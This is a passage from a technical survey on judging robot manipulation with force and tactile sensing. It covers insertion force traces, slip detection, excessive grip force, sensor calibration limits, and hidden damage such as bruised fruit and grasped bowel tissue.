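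Giving a policy force data does not guarantee that it will use less force. On the gear task, TA-VLA, which also receives force readings, reached a peak force of 13.5 newtons, compared with 12.5 for π0. When Li's team trained π0 to predict upcoming forces as well, its success rate on the task rose from 63.3% to 70.0% (from 19 to 21 of 30 attempts), but its peak force rose to 13.6 newtons. These changes are small and could be due to chance, but a developer who looked only at success rates would have kept the version with the higher peak force.

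### When success includes the right force

Liu and colleagues included force in their definition of success. Their humanoid received instructions such as "Wipe the table with gentle pressure", which specified gentle, firm or strong force. In simulation, each attempt had to pass up to three checks. The robot had to complete the task. The average force the policy commanded had to fall in the range for the instruction, for example 0 to 9 newtons for gentle and 12 to 22 for strong. The average force the hand exerted had to be within 5 newtons of the commanded average.

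| Version of the policy, 90 attempts each | Task completed | ... with the requested force level | ... and the force delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No torque readings | 81.1% | 53.3% | 40.0% |
| Current joint torques, trained to predict future ones | 75.6% | 63.3% | 57.8% |
| Full system, with a history of joint torques | 94.4% | 90.0% | 82.2% |

The version without torque readings loses half of its successes when force is taken into account. It completes the task slightly more often than the version with current joint torques, but scores almost 18 points lower when all three checks are applied together.

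Some of the lost successes seem to have involved too little force. When lifting a box, the version without torque readings passed every attempt under the gentle instruction and none under the other two, which suggests that it used a similar light grip each time. A robot can therefore fail these checks by pressing too lightly as well as by pressing too hard.

Success criteria based on average force would miss a short overload. If a robot wipes with 5 newtons for 10 seconds, except for a tenth of a second at 100 newtons, the average is just under 6 newtons, well within the gentle range. The criteria would also need a limit on peak force to catch this.

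### Jams and incomplete insertions in the force trace

A force recording can also help decide whether the robot completed the task at all, which is where camera-based judges do worst on assembly. Parés-Morlans and colleagues show how the force at the wrist develops in three attempts to insert a power plug:

| Outcome | After the first contact | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Plug fully in | Force while the plug searches for the holes, then almost none as it enters | Sharp rise as the plug reaches its stop |
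| Jammed at the rim | Force builds up and levels off | Force stays high, and the plug has not entered |
| Not pushed in all the way | Force during the search, then almost none as it enters | No final rise |

The force drops as the plug enters, much as it did when the waterproof connector in *REASSEMBLE* lined up with its socket. In the attempt that stopped too early, the plug was correctly aligned and partly inserted. On video, this could easily be mistaken for a finished insertion, but the missing rise in force shows that it was incomplete.

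A limit on peak force cannot distinguish a jammed plug from a fully inserted one, because force is high in both cases. A judge could tell them apart by the order of events, requiring contact, then a drop in force while the plug moves forward, then a sharp rise at about the expected depth. The robot can calculate depth from its joint positions, and checking it keeps the judge from mistaking a jam for full insertion, the mistake GPT-6 Astra made in *TacZero*. Signal temporal logic can express this sequence, so an engineer could write it as a rule in a tool like *SPECOLA*.

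Jams can also cause excessive force. In the failed insertions that Dong and colleagues examined, the connector often caught on the rim or entered at a slight angle. Once it jammed, the planned movement often kept advancing, and the corrections did not pull back far enough to free it. A judge could flag such jams by checking for high force without forward movement, even if the robot later inserted the connector.

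The three plug traces are single examples, and the researchers did not test how reliably a program could use them to sort attempts. To test how much their policy depended on force, they trained and ran a version that received random noise in place of the sensor readings, with 40 attempts per task. Success in pushing a button until it locked fell from 75.0% to 17.5%, and success in inserting a key fell from 60.0% to 5.0%. The keys looked identical but differed in length, and the lock hid the tip, so only the force showed when a key had reached its stop. For the power plug, success fell from 57.5% to 40.0%, which could be chance. A judge would probably also benefit most from force readings on tasks where the camera shows the least.

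Parés-Morlans and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the robot completed the task within 60 seconds, and stated no force limit. But the force trace that confirms an insertion also contains the peak force, so a judge could check both the insertion and the peak force with the same sensor.

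## Detecting slip and wrong grip force with tactile sensors

A tactile sensor sits on the finger, so it measures the squeezing force that cancels out at the wrist. With the 0.3-kilogram cup, a pad on one finger would bear 4 newtons of normal force in the light hold and 30 newtons in the heavy one, plus about 1.5 newtons of shear force in both cases, half the cup's weight. From these two forces and the coefficient of friction, a judge can work out how close the cup came to slipping and how much harder than necessary the robot squeezed it.

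### How contact becomes data

In an optical tactile sensor, a small camera films the back of a soft gel. *GelSight* (Yuan, Dong and Adelson, 2017) describes a widely used design in which a thin reflective coating covers a transparent gel. When an object presses into the gel, the coating takes on its shape. Lights of different colours shine on the coating from different directions, so a program can calculate the shape of the dent from the shading. Versions for robot fingers resolve details of 30 to 100 micrometres. Black dots under the coating, called markers, show how far the gel has moved sideways.

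A magnetic skin is a soft rubber layer containing magnetic particles. Pressing or dragging the rubber moves the particles, and chips underneath measure the change in the magnetic field. The skin that Zhao, Haldar and colleagues (2025) used in *Touch begins where vision ends* outputs 15 numbers per reading. The patch in *Training Tactile Sensors to Learn Force Sensing from Each Other* (2025) has 16 sensing points in a square grid, and each measures deformation in three directions, so it captures both normal and shear force. Nearby magnets, motors and steel objects can disturb these sensors.

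Resistive arrays contain a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. In a capacitive array, pressure pushes two conducting layers closer together, which increases the charge they can store. Both kinds produce a map of pressure, like a coarse grey image. *SlipSense* (Jian, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a resistive array with 942 sensing elements on about six square centimetres, read 240 times per second. The array measures only pressure perpendicular to its surface, so a program has to infer sideways loading from how the pressure pattern changes over time.

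### From marker movement to newtons

For a gel with markers, a program can estimate the forces in four steps:

1. Record where the markers are when nothing touches the gel.
2. During contact, subtract these positions from the current ones to get each marker's displacement.
3. Separate the movement that all markers share from the movement that spreads them apart.
4. Convert both parts to newtons with factors from a calibration.

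The third step works because the two forces move the gel differently. Shear drags neighbouring markers in the same direction, while normal force pushes the gel outward from the contact. Suppose the light hold on the cup moves four markers around the contact like this:

| Marker | Sideways | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Left of the contact | 0.04 mm to the left | 0.10 mm |
| Right of the contact | 0.04 mm to the right | 0.10 mm |
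| Above the contact | 0 mm | 0.06 mm |
| Below the contact | 0 mm | 0.14 mm |

On average, the markers moved 0.10 millimetres down and not at all sideways. Once the program subtracts this average, each marker has moved 0.04 millimetres away from the centre. If the calibration gave 15 newtons of shear per millimetre of shared movement and 100 newtons of normal force per millimetre of spreading, the shear force is 1.5 newtons and the normal force is 4 newtons.

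Yuan and colleagues used the same separation in *VTAM* to train a robot policy. They averaged the movement over the whole tactile image as a stand-in for shear and used its expansion as a stand-in for normal force. They skipped the fourth step, so their numbers had no unit. A judge could use such values to tell whether a grip became firmer during an attempt, but could not compare them with a limit in newtons.

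Two fixed factors are a simplification, since a press in one place also moves markers elsewhere. A fuller linear version multiplies the list of all displacements U by a stiffness matrix K:

F = KU.

For a flat gel with known elasticity, an engineer can calculate K from theory. *Gaussian Process-Based Active Exploration Strategies in Vision and Touch* (2025) instead fitted K to measurements, because the sensor had a curved surface and moulding can change a gel's properties. The researchers placed the sensor firmly on a force-torque sensor and adjusted K until the calculated forces matched the measured ones. Soft gels also respond less linearly as the load grows, so Yuan, Dong and Adelson trained a neural network to make the conversion.

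*TacEva* (Cong, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a calibration of this kind. The researchers mounted a small ball on a force-torque sensor, and a robot arm brought the tactile sensor and the ball together in steps of 0.1 millimetres until they touched. At each contact point, the robot then pressed to four random depths and shifted slightly sideways, so the data included shear. The researchers stored every tactile image with the three forces and the position of the ball. They trained a network on 70% of these examples, used 20% to choose its best version and tested it on the remaining 10%.

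Tactile sensors can estimate normal force fairly accurately. *ACTS* (2026) calibrated GelSight Mini sensors with known normal loads from 0.07 to 15 newtons, and the estimates were off by 0.32 newtons on average over 4,709 samples. That error is small compared with the 1.35-newton difference between the median grip forces of Sarusi's two policies, so such a sensor could often have told individual attempts apart. *ACTS* does not report an equivalent error for shear.

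### Why the rim of a contact slides first

A grip holds as long as the ratio of shear force to normal force stays below the friction coefficient. For the light grip on the cup, the ratio is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the grip uses about three quarters of the available friction.

The same limit applies at every point of the contact. A rounded fingertip presses hardest in the middle and hardly at all at the rim, so the rim has the least friction to resist the load and slides first. The sliding area then grows inward as the load increases. In the textbook model of an elastic ball pressed against a flat surface, with constant normal force and slowly rising shear,

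share of the contact area that still sticks = (1 − shear ÷ (friction coefficient × normal force))^(2/3).

When the shear force is half the friction limit, 63% of the contact area still sticks. At 90% of the limit, only 22% sticks, and at the limit the whole contact slides, which engineers call gross slip. The model also predicts that a thin strip at the rim slides under any shear. Incipient slip is therefore not a failure in itself, and a judge should consider how far the sliding has spread.

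Incipient slip is barely visible from outside the sensor. *Robust Learning-Based Incipient Slip Detection using the PapillArray Optical Tactile Sensor* (2023) notes that it generally involves no large-scale movement between finger and object, which also makes it hard to verify. Not every tactile sensor captures it either. In *Slip detection for grasp stabilisation with a multi-fingered tactile robot hand* (2020), a preliminary look at the hand's data showed no sign of it. Incipient slip can be very short, so whether a sensor captures it depends on the sensor's frame rate and on the shape and material of its surface.

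Engineers can make incipient slip easier to detect. *A Biomimetic Tactile Fingerprint Induces Incipient Slip* (2020) added fingerprint-like ridges to a soft sensor. After the sensor detected incipient slip on unfamiliar objects, the robot could pull the sensor back another 0.6 to 1.0 millimetres, steadily reducing the pressure, before the whole object slid.

### Detecting slip from the force ratio

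When a sensor measures both forces, a program can compare their ratio with the friction coefficient:

1. Measure the normal force and the shear force at each finger.
2. Divide the shear force by the normal force.
3. Raise an alarm when the ratio exceeds a chosen share of the friction coefficient, such as 80%.

Suppose the robot holds the cup still with 4 newtons while someone pours in 10 grams of water per second. The friction coefficient is 0.5, so the alarm is set to a ratio of 0.40.

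| Time | Water added | Shear force per finger | Ratio | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 g | 1.47 N | 0.37 | Holding |
| 2.7 s | 27 g | 1.60 N | 0.40 | Alarm, still holding |
| 6.0 s | 60 g | 1.76 N | 0.44 | Alarm, still holding |
| 10.8 s | 108 g | 2.00 N | 0.50 | Cup begins to slide |

The slip alarm comes about eight seconds before the cup slides, which gives the robot time to tighten its grip. *Tactile Behaviors with the Vision-Based Tactile Sensor FingerVision* (Yamaguchi and Atkeson, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot tightened its grip on a paper cup as water flowed in, without breaking the cup. A judge given the force recording afterwards could see how close an attempt came to failing, even if the cup never moved.

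The method fails if the assumed friction is wrong. A damp cup with a friction coefficient of 0.3 would start to slide at a ratio of 0.3 while the robot was still lifting it, and the alarm at 0.40 would never go off. Force errors matter too, because at a true grip of 4 newtons, an error of 0.32 newtons in the normal force is enough to change the calculated ratio from 0.37 to 0.40.

*FORTE* (2025) describes a variant that uses how fast the shear force changes, so it does not need a friction value. But setting a cup on a table also changes the shear force quickly, so a judge must account for the robot's movement. *FORTE* also warns that the time needed to estimate forces can delay the alarm. This delay matters when a robot is trying to save a grasp, but it hardly affects a judge that works from a complete recording.

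### Detecting slip from movement and vibration

A program can also look for sliding in the gel's movement, without estimating forces:

1. Find the markers inside the contact area.
2. Compare their movement with that of the object or the centre of the contact.
3. Count the markers that no longer follow the object.
4. Raise an alarm when too small a share of the contact still sticks.

Yamaguchi and Atkeson's sensor, FingerVision, has a transparent skin instead of an opaque coating, so its camera can see the object and detect when it slides against the finger. This worked even with origami, which is too light to produce a measurable contact force. However, the program has to distinguish the object from the background, which an opaque coating would hide.

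Friction also makes a sliding contact vibrate. To detect this, a program can proceed as follows:

1. Measure the finger's acceleration thousands of times per second.
2. Filter out the slow movement of the gripper.
3. Calculate how strongly the finger vibrates at different frequencies over the last few milliseconds.
4. Raise an alarm when the result resembles sliding friction.

A single vibration sensor is enough to detect slip, but it also picks up collisions and motors. *Incipient Slip Detection by Vibration Injection into Soft Sensor* (2024) states that incipient slip is difficult to tell from gross slip using vibration. There is also no friction vibration to measure until something slides, so a quiet recording cannot show whether the grip force was well above what was needed to prevent slip or barely enough.

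A judge also has to consider the task, because slip can be a sign of success. In *Maintaining Grasps within Slipping Bound by Monitoring Incipient Slip* (2018), a robot screwed a cap onto a bottle. Its fingers began to slip on the cap when the cap reached the end of the thread, and the robot used that slip to decide when to stop.

### How early and how reliably sensors detect slip

In *A Neuromorphic Incipient Slip Detection System using Papillae Morphology*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a soft fingertip with rings of small pillars. The pillars are tallest in the middle, so the outer ones slide first. An event camera inside the fingertip records how they bend. The researchers dragged the fingertip across a transparent plate 864 times while a second camera behind the plate filmed the pillar tips. They labeled slip incipient once any pillar slid and gross once the central one did. A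 neural network distinguished no slip, incipient slip and gross slip with 94.33% accuracy from 30-millisecond pieces of the event camera's recordings.

In the test of warning time, a robot held a loose plate in place with the fingertip, then slowly backed away until the plate slid down under its own weight. In every trial, the network detected incipient slip at least 360 milliseconds before gross slip. When the fingertip also moved sideways, the average warning time was 691 milliseconds.

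These times apply to a grip that weakens slowly. The fingertip backed away at 0.3 to 0.7 millimetres per second, or at most a quarter of a millimetre in 360 milliseconds. The warning would probably be much shorter if someone knocked the object out of the grip. Lu and colleagues tested only flat acrylic, not curved or soft objects or other textures.

The network most often confused a steady hold with a steady slide, because the pillars hardly bend any further once they are all sliding. A judge with the complete recording could partly correct for this by checking for incipient slip just beforehand.

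Jian and colleagues measured how quickly a detector reacts once sliding begins. They combined their pressure array with a vibration sensor and mounted both on a gripper fixed to a table. A person only opened and closed the gripper, while a motorised stand pulled objects through the grip at 2 to 18 millimetres per second. The stand recorded its position to 0.02 millimetres, and the researchers counted a slip as starting once the object had moved 0.07 millimetres. They tested 37 objects, including nine they had kept out of training.

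The detector recognised 76% of slips within 20.8 milliseconds. At the highest speed, an object moves less than 0.4 millimetres in that time, or about 0.45 millimetres including the movement that defines the start of the slip. In a video where one pixel covers half a millimetre, this movement would be less than one pixel. Most of the late detections came at the lowest speed, where both the change in pressure and the vibration are weak.

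Jian and colleagues report a much higher F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, when the pressure array and vibration sensor were combined. Averaged over no contact, holding and slipping, the score was 96.7% with both sensors and between 81% and 84% with either one alone. The pressure array tended to register a change of grip as slip, while the vibration sensor reacted to the gripper shaking after it let go.

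On familiar objects, the detector wrongly reported slip in 1.33% of all readings. At 240 readings per second, that would be about 32 false reports in a ten-second attempt. A judge that failed an attempt because of a single slip reading could fail almost every attempt. Requiring several slip readings in a row would work better, although clusters of false reports would still cause some attempts to be failed wrongly.

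The researchers also installed the detector on a robot hand without retraining it. Four people pulled on ten unfamiliar objects in various directions, and the detector recognised all 100 slips without a false alarm. The hand tightened its grip and kept hold of the object in 95 cases. In the other five, a cable lay near the edge of the sensor, and the tightening fingers pushed the cable out. A judge that counted every slip as a failure would have been wrong in 95 of the 100 cases. A camera-based judge might have missed how close the hand came to losing the object.

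### Recognising a grip that is too strong

The two forces that warn of slip also show how much grip was unnecessary. Engineers can express this as a safety factor:

safety factor = friction coefficient × normal force ÷ shear force.

A factor of 1 means that the object is about to slide. While the cup is held still, the factor is about 1.4 for the light grip and about 10 for the heavy grip. But a grip that looks excessive while the cup is still may be barely enough when the arm speeds up. During an upward acceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared, the shear force rises to 2 newtons per finger, and the factor falls to 1.0 for the light grip and 7.5 for the heavy grip. The lowest factor over the whole attempt is therefore the fairest measure. By this measure, the heavy grip was 7.5 times as strong as it had to be.

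A judge needs the friction coefficient to calculate the necessary grip force, but can infer only a minimum value for it from an attempt without slip. The heavy grip held the cup at a ratio of 0.05, so the coefficient was at least 0.05. If the cup had been covered in oil, a grip of 30 newtons might have been necessary.

Other attempts with the same object can help show whether the grip was too strong. If one of them held the cup with 4 newtons during the same movement, then 30 newtons was at least 7.5 times the force needed, whatever the exact friction. The robot could also measure friction directly by letting the object slide slightly at the start and recording the ratio of sideways force to grip force at which it begins to move. That takes extra time and is risky with a fragile object.

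An optical sensor may avoid the problem, because the share of the contact area that sticks depends directly on how much of the available friction the grip uses. In the model of the elastic ball, about 41% of the contact area sticks in the light hold and 93% in the heavy one. A judge could tell the two holds apart without knowing the friction coefficient or converting anything to newtons. Estimates of the safety factor would be rough for very strong grips, since 90% sticking corresponds to a factor of about 7 and 95% to about 14, but either value would show that the grip was far stronger than necessary.

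A grip with an excessive safety factor may cause no damage, and a soft object may bruise even under a grip that only just holds it.

### Comparing vision and touch

The best-known early comparison of vision and touch for predicting grasp success is *The Feeling of Success* (2017) by Calandra and colleagues. They recorded more than 9,000 grasps with a gripper that had a GelSight sensor on each finger, then trained neural networks to predict whether a grasp would hold, using camera images, tactile images or both. Adding touch made the predictions more accurate. In a 2018 follow-up, *More Than a Feeling*, they used such predictions to choose how the robot should adjust its grip, which also let it grasp with less force.

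Predicting whether a grasp will hold is close to what a judge does. Much recent work instead measures whether touch makes a policy more successful. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, tested whether a robot can do without its wrist camera if it has resistive pads on its fingers. They trained policies to imitate human demonstrations and varied only whether these received wrist images and tactile readings. All of the policies also received images from two other cameras. Each policy made 60 attempts per task:

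| Successful attempts out of 60 | No wrist camera or touch | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 13 | 30 | 49 | 43 |
| Inserting a plug | 9 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 13 | 28 | 43 | 39 |

On all three tasks, touch helped more than the wrist camera. The difference was statistically significant for the bag and the whiteboard but not for the plug. Touch made less difference in simpler placement tasks. With a rigid block, policies with and without touch both succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts. With a sponge, which the robot had to place without deforming it, the policy with touch succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts and the one without in 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

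In the whiteboard task, much of the benefit of touch sensing came before any wiping. When the wrist camera was not used, the robot picked up the eraser in 48 of 60 attempts with touch sensing and in 23 without it. Once it had the eraser, it completed the task in 43 of 48 attempts with touch sensing and in 13 of 23 without it.

Yang and colleagues used only one robot, one type of tactile sensor and one policy-training method. They trained each policy from a single random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The significance tests account for chance variation in the 60 attempts but not in training, so another seed could change the results.

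The study also tested policies rather than judges, and touch may help the two in different situations. A robot reaching into an opaque bag needs touch to find the marker, but a judge can watch whether the marker comes out. With the plug, the gap that decides success may still be hidden at the end, so touch might help a judge more. Researchers could test this by having the same judge assess Yang and colleagues' recordings with and without the tactile data. The recordings cover 1,396 demonstrations, 138 of them unsuccessful, and include data from all cameras and both tactile pads.

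Zhao and colleagues compared two similar policies, one with their magnetic skin and one without, on four precise tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and swiping a card. When they moved the target objects to new positions, the policy with touch succeeded in 54 of 120 attempts and the one without in 38. When they changed the background instead, each policy failed all 120 attempts, so touch could not make up for misleading camera images. After they trained the touch policy on images with many artificial backgrounds, it succeeded in 62 of 120 attempts in new scenes.

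A model may also fail to use tactile data well. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison of policies on eight simulated tasks, the best policy without touch succeeded 48.0% of the time on average. Three earlier policies with touch, none of them pretrained on large tactile datasets, averaged between 30.0% and 48.0%, while *VTAM* reached 83.4%. The policies differ in other ways, so touch alone does not explain the gap. Yuan and colleagues point out that a policy can make little use of touch when the camera images already explain most of its training data. The same could happen to a judge that learns from human verdicts based on video.

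### Where tactile sensors fail

A tactile sensor measures only the contact on its pad. If an object rests partly on the bare edge of the finger, some of the grip force bypasses the sensor. For example, if 10 newtons of a 30-newton grip act outside the pad, the sensor reads 20 newtons. A judge can treat readings with caution when the contact reaches the edge of the pressure map.

Strong forces can also exceed the sensor's range. *WT-UMI* (2026) describes resistive pads whose response rises steeply at first and then levels off. If the response followed 1 − e^(−force ÷ 10 N), it would reach 95% of its maximum at 30 newtons and 99.3% at 50. At 50 newtons, a reading one percentage point too low would give an estimate of 41 newtons. *WT-UMI* extended the usable range with a gel pad that spreads the pressure. A saturated sensor can still show that a grip exceeded some lower limit, but its readings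 cannot be used to rank the strongest grips.

Gel sensors also have limits. To avoid damage, Cong and colleagues pressed their GelSight sensors with no more than 1.83 newtons of normal force, although the small ball they used concentrated the load. *ACTS* calibrated such a sensor up to 15 newtons. A grip of 30 newtons exceeds both ranges, so an estimate in newtons would be unreliable for hard grips, where a judge most needs it.

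Soft materials also recover slowly after a load, so the same force can produce a different image when the grip is tightening than when it is loosening. This effect is called hysteresis. Huang and colleagues found that a single tactile image does not determine the force, so they gave their model a series of recent images. *Training Tactile Sensors to Learn Force Sensing from Each Other* covered both directions by recording training data while the normal and shear forces rose and then fell. A judge that ignores hysteresis might mistake deformation left by an earlier squeeze for a firm grip.

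Readings can drift even when nothing touches the sensor. Replacing a worn pad changes them too, and Yang and colleagues observed different baseline readings after replacing theirs. Subtracting a new no-contact reading before each attempt corrects a shifted baseline, but not a change in how strongly the pad responds to force. *Zero-Shot Transfer of Force Map Estimation Across GelSight Mini Sensors* (2026) used data from 25 combinations of gels and sensor units, which differed in image background, gel thickness and stiffness. *ACTS* does not assume its calibration would work on another sensor of the same type. If an engineer replaces a gel between two sets of attempts, an apparent difference in grip force could come from the gel.

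Slip detection seems less sensitive to such changes than force measurement. Jian and colleagues tested their detector on five sensor units over four months without calibrating each unit. On a robot hand, its F1 score was 94.4% with two fingers and 87.2% with three. An engineer might therefore need only a short check to move a slip detector to a new gripper, but would need a fresh calibration to apply a force limit.

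When a robot uses a tool, its tactile sensors touch the tool, not the object the tool works on. If a screwdriver slips out of a screw head while the fingers hold its handle firmly, the sensors register a sudden change in load but no slip between finger and handle. The robot could cause a similar change by lifting the screwdriver on purpose. To tell the two apart, a judge would have to compare the change in load with the robot's planned movement or see the screwdriver's tip on camera.

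## Detecting crushing and latent damage

Whether a squeeze harms an object depends on how the material responds. If it deforms elastically, as a rubber ball does, the object returns to its original shape when the fingers let go. If it deforms permanently, a dent remains. If it fractures, the material separates, as when an eggshell cracks.

A camera can show elastic deformation only while the gripper is squeezing the object. A dent lasts longer, but someone may have to turn the object to find it, because it lies where a finger pressed. A hairline crack can close when the pressure ends, though a wide one stays visible.

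Soft materials also recover slowly, so a picture taken right after release can make a dent look worse than it is. *V2F* (2026), a method for choosing how hard to grip date fruits, therefore uses a camera to measure each fruit before the grasp and again after the fruit has had time to recover. It treats any remaining difference as a sign of permanent damage. The method aims to keep the grip force below the bioyield point, the load at which fruit tissue starts to give way permanently. A fruit bruised inside could still pass the camera check if its outer dimensions had recovered.

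### Cracks and dents in the force curve

A gripper that measures both its grip force and the distance between its fingers can detect damage as it happens. An engineer plots the force against how far the fingers have closed since touching the object. For a perfectly elastic object, the force follows the same line when the fingers open as when they close.

When a gripped object cracks, the force drops suddenly even though the fingers have not opened, because the broken part no longer carries its share of the load. If the gripper holds force constant instead of position, the fingers jerk inward. When the material yields without cracking, the force rises more slowly as the fingers close, and on release it reaches zero before the fingers are back where they first touched the object.

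Suppose a gripper squeezes a plum, and the force rises by 10 newtons per millimetre of travel. At 20 newtons the flesh starts to yield, and the next millimetre adds only 5 newtons. When the gripper opens, the force falls by 10 newtons per millimetre.

| Finger travel since first contact | Force while closing | Force while opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 5 N | 0 N |
| 1 mm | 10 N | 5 N |
| 2 mm | 20 N | 15 N |
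| 3 mm | 25 N | 25 N |

As the gripper opens, the fingers lose contact 0.5 millimetres short of where they first touched the plum, so the plum is now half a millimetre narrower. If both sides gave way equally, each dent is a quarter of a millimetre deep, or half a pixel in a video where one pixel covers half a millimetre. The area between the closing and opening force curves is the energy the plum did not return. Closing took 42.5 millijoules and opening returned about 31, so about 11 millijoules went into the flesh. If the gripper had stopped at 20 newtons, the two curves would have coincided.

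However, a gap between the curves doesn't prove damage. Gel pads and many soft foods lose energy in every squeeze, and friction in the gripper has a similar effect. An engineer can measure the gripper's share by squeezing a steel block. The robot can also wait a minute and touch the plum again. If contact starts at the original width, the dent was temporary.

Force can also drop suddenly when an object slips out of the fingers and stops pushing back. A second, gentle squeeze can help tell a slip from damage, because a cracked object usually gives way more easily than it did before.

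Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, recorded data of this kind for 270 pieces of fruit and vegetables. While a gripper closed on each one, they measured the force F, the depth of the dent L and the contact area A, and calculated the stiffness of the material as

stiffness = (3F ÷ 4L) × √(π ÷ A).

They averaged this value over the closing movement. For an elastic object that fits the model, the value stays constant as the grip tightens, so a judge could treat a fall as a sign that the object is yielding.

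### How robot studies check for damage

*TacPAC* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that predicts its tactile sensor readings and uses the actual readings to correct its movements. The robot carried a potato chip between two plates in one task and moved three fruits onto a tray in another. An attempt failed if the chip or any fruit was visibly damaged.

| Successful attempts out of 20 | Potato chip | Three fruits |
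|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 12 | 6 |
| Touch with prediction, no corrections | 13 | 10 |
| Touch with corrections, no prediction | 9 | 5 |
| Full system | 18 | 13 |

The full system did best, but with 20 attempts each, its lead over the cameras-only version on either task could be due to chance. The version that reacted to touch without a prediction did slightly worse than the cameras-only version. Ma and colleagues suggest that touch readings can make a robot abandon a plan that was already right when it has no prediction to compare them with. The scores combine crushed objects with dropped and missed ones, so they don't show how often the robot pressed too hard.

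"No visible damage" is a better test for a chip than for a fruit, because too much force usually breaks a thin, brittle chip visibly, while a fruit can bruise under its skin. Ma and colleagues do not report cutting the fruit open or checking it again later, so the 13 successes could include bruised fruit.

The egg and toothpaste results in *VisForce* also come from 20 attempts each, so the 70% success rate for the egg is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 86%. An attempt counted as a success if the robot lifted the object without letting it slip, dropping it, or damaging or deforming it with excessive force, but *VisForce* gives no procedure for checking the damage. A hairline crack in an eggshell is easier to miss than a leaking tube, and holding the egg against a bright light would help to find it.

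*VisForce* identified forces that were too low and too high for each object. For the egg, it set 0.12, 0.4 and 1.0 newtons per finger, with the lowest value meant to let the egg slip and the highest to break it. These are forces at the hand's actuators, so they do not show how much force an eggshell can take, but a judge could still use them to recognise a dangerous grip by the same hand.

*Design and experimental investigation of the grasping system*, a study of an air-driven soft gripper, found that above a certain pressure, squeezing harder barely improved the success rate but could dent tender produce. The study tested tomatoes for damage but did not quantify microscopic or storage-related damage in other produce.

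*ANGEL* (2025), which presents a gripper for harvesting fruit, is one of the few robot studies that checked for damage again days after handling. None of its tomatoes showed damage right after harvest, but up to 9% had bruises five days later, so a judge on harvest day would have passed them all. *ANGEL* found no published bruising rates for manual picking, so it is unclear how many tomatoes a careful person would have bruised.

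### Bruised apples

An impact on an apple breaks cells beneath the skin, and compounds from the broken cells react with oxygen and turn brown. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found a zone of dead cells in the pulp after such impacts (*Dynamic Prediction Model for Initial Apple Damage*, 2023). During the first day, the flesh is often brown while the peel looks unchanged (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, *Deep spectral–spatial learning for robust bruise detection and internal damage estimation*, 2026).

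Very weak impacts are enough. Nturambirwe, Perold and Opara (2021), in *Classification Learning of Latent Bruise Damage to Apples*, dropped a 64-gram steel ball onto Golden Delicious apples from heights of 2 to 32 centimetres. The energy of such an impact is

energy = mass × gravitational acceleration × drop height,

or 0.013 to 0.2 joules in this experiment. An hour later, bruises from the 2-centimetre drop were practically invisible to the naked eye and to a smartphone camera. After the 4-centimetre drop, a very attentive viewer could notice slight discoloration on some apples. A camera for short-wave infrared light, which the eye cannot see, showed the bruises from both heights.

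A 250-gram apple has 0.013 joules of kinetic energy after falling about 5 millimetres, and a 1-kilogram gripper moving at 0.16 metres per second has the same energy. A robot that lets go of an apple just above the table might therefore bruise it with no sign in the video. The comparison is rough, because a flat table spreads the impact over a larger area than a small steel ball does.

Nturambirwe and colleagues also trained four programs to recognise bruises from the infrared data. In tests on hour-old bruises from the two weakest impacts, the programs missed none, although some mistook sound tissue for bruised tissue. The tests were small, and the researchers had already marked the part of the apple each program had to assess.

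Ryu's team followed stronger bruises for longer. They hit 87 Fuji apples with energies of 0.147, 0.294 or 0.539 joules, stored them at about 4 °C and cut some open on each of six days between day 1 and day 18. On all six days, the strongest impact had left a significantly larger brown area than the weakest. The area showed no clear growth after day 1, so cutting the apples open then would have revealed about as much as waiting until day 18. However, the team cut open only four or five apples per impact level on each of the six days, so they could have missed slow growth.

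Other fruit can behave differently. *Physiological Response of Stored Pomegranate Fruit Affected by Simulated Impact* found that bruise size depended on storage time and temperature as well as on the impact. If a researcher stores the fruit from one robot in a warm room and the fruit from another in a refrigerator, any difference in bruising may be due more to the storage temperature than to the robots.

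Ryu and colleagues also tested whether a camera could detect bruises without cutting the fruit open. They trained a neural network on images that recorded red and near-infrared light in 28 narrow bands. Its F1 score for finding bruises was 0.98, and its estimates of the brown area inside correlated at 0.82 with the area measured in the cut fruit. The F1 score is less independent evidence than the correlation, because the researchers had marked the bruises using images from the same camera. Even so, inspecting an apple with this kind of camera after an attempt could reveal damage that ordinary video misses.

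### Bowel tissue in surgical graspers

In keyhole surgery, surgeons hold tissue with long, thin graspers, and friction in the instrument hides much of what they would otherwise feel. *Design and Validation of a Grasping Force Measuring Vibrotactile Feedback Add-On* notes that surgeons often misjudge their grip force and sometimes grip much harder than necessary.

Barrie, Russell and colleagues (2018) tested what such grips do to tissue in *An in vivo analysis of safe laparoscopic grasping thresholds for colorectal surgery*. A surgeon grasped the colon of an anaesthetised pig with forces of 10, 20, 40, 50 and 70 newtons, for 5, 30 and 60 seconds each. A sensor in the instrument's handle recorded the force 100 times per second. The researchers then removed the tissue and used histology, staining thin slices and measuring the two muscle layers under a microscope. They compared these measurements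 with ungrasped parts of the colon.

They summarized each grasp by its impulse, which they call the force–time product. At the intended force, a steady 20 newtons for 30 seconds, the product would have been 600 newton-seconds. In the actual grasp, the force peaked at 46 newtons and the product was 1,017 newton-seconds. A judge that relied on the intended force would have badly underestimated the load on the tissue.

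| Intended grasp | Measured force–time product | Muscle layers with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 N for 5 s | 56 N·s | Circular |
| 40 N for 5 s | 271 N·s | Neither |
| 50 N for 5 s | 343 N·s | Both |
| 20 N for 30 s | 1,017 N·s | Longitudinal |

Every significant change occurred above 300 newton-seconds, except in the grasp at 10 newtons. That exception may be a coincidence, because the researchers compared two muscle layers under 15 conditions, and in 30 comparisons at the usual 5% level, one or two are expected to look significant by chance.

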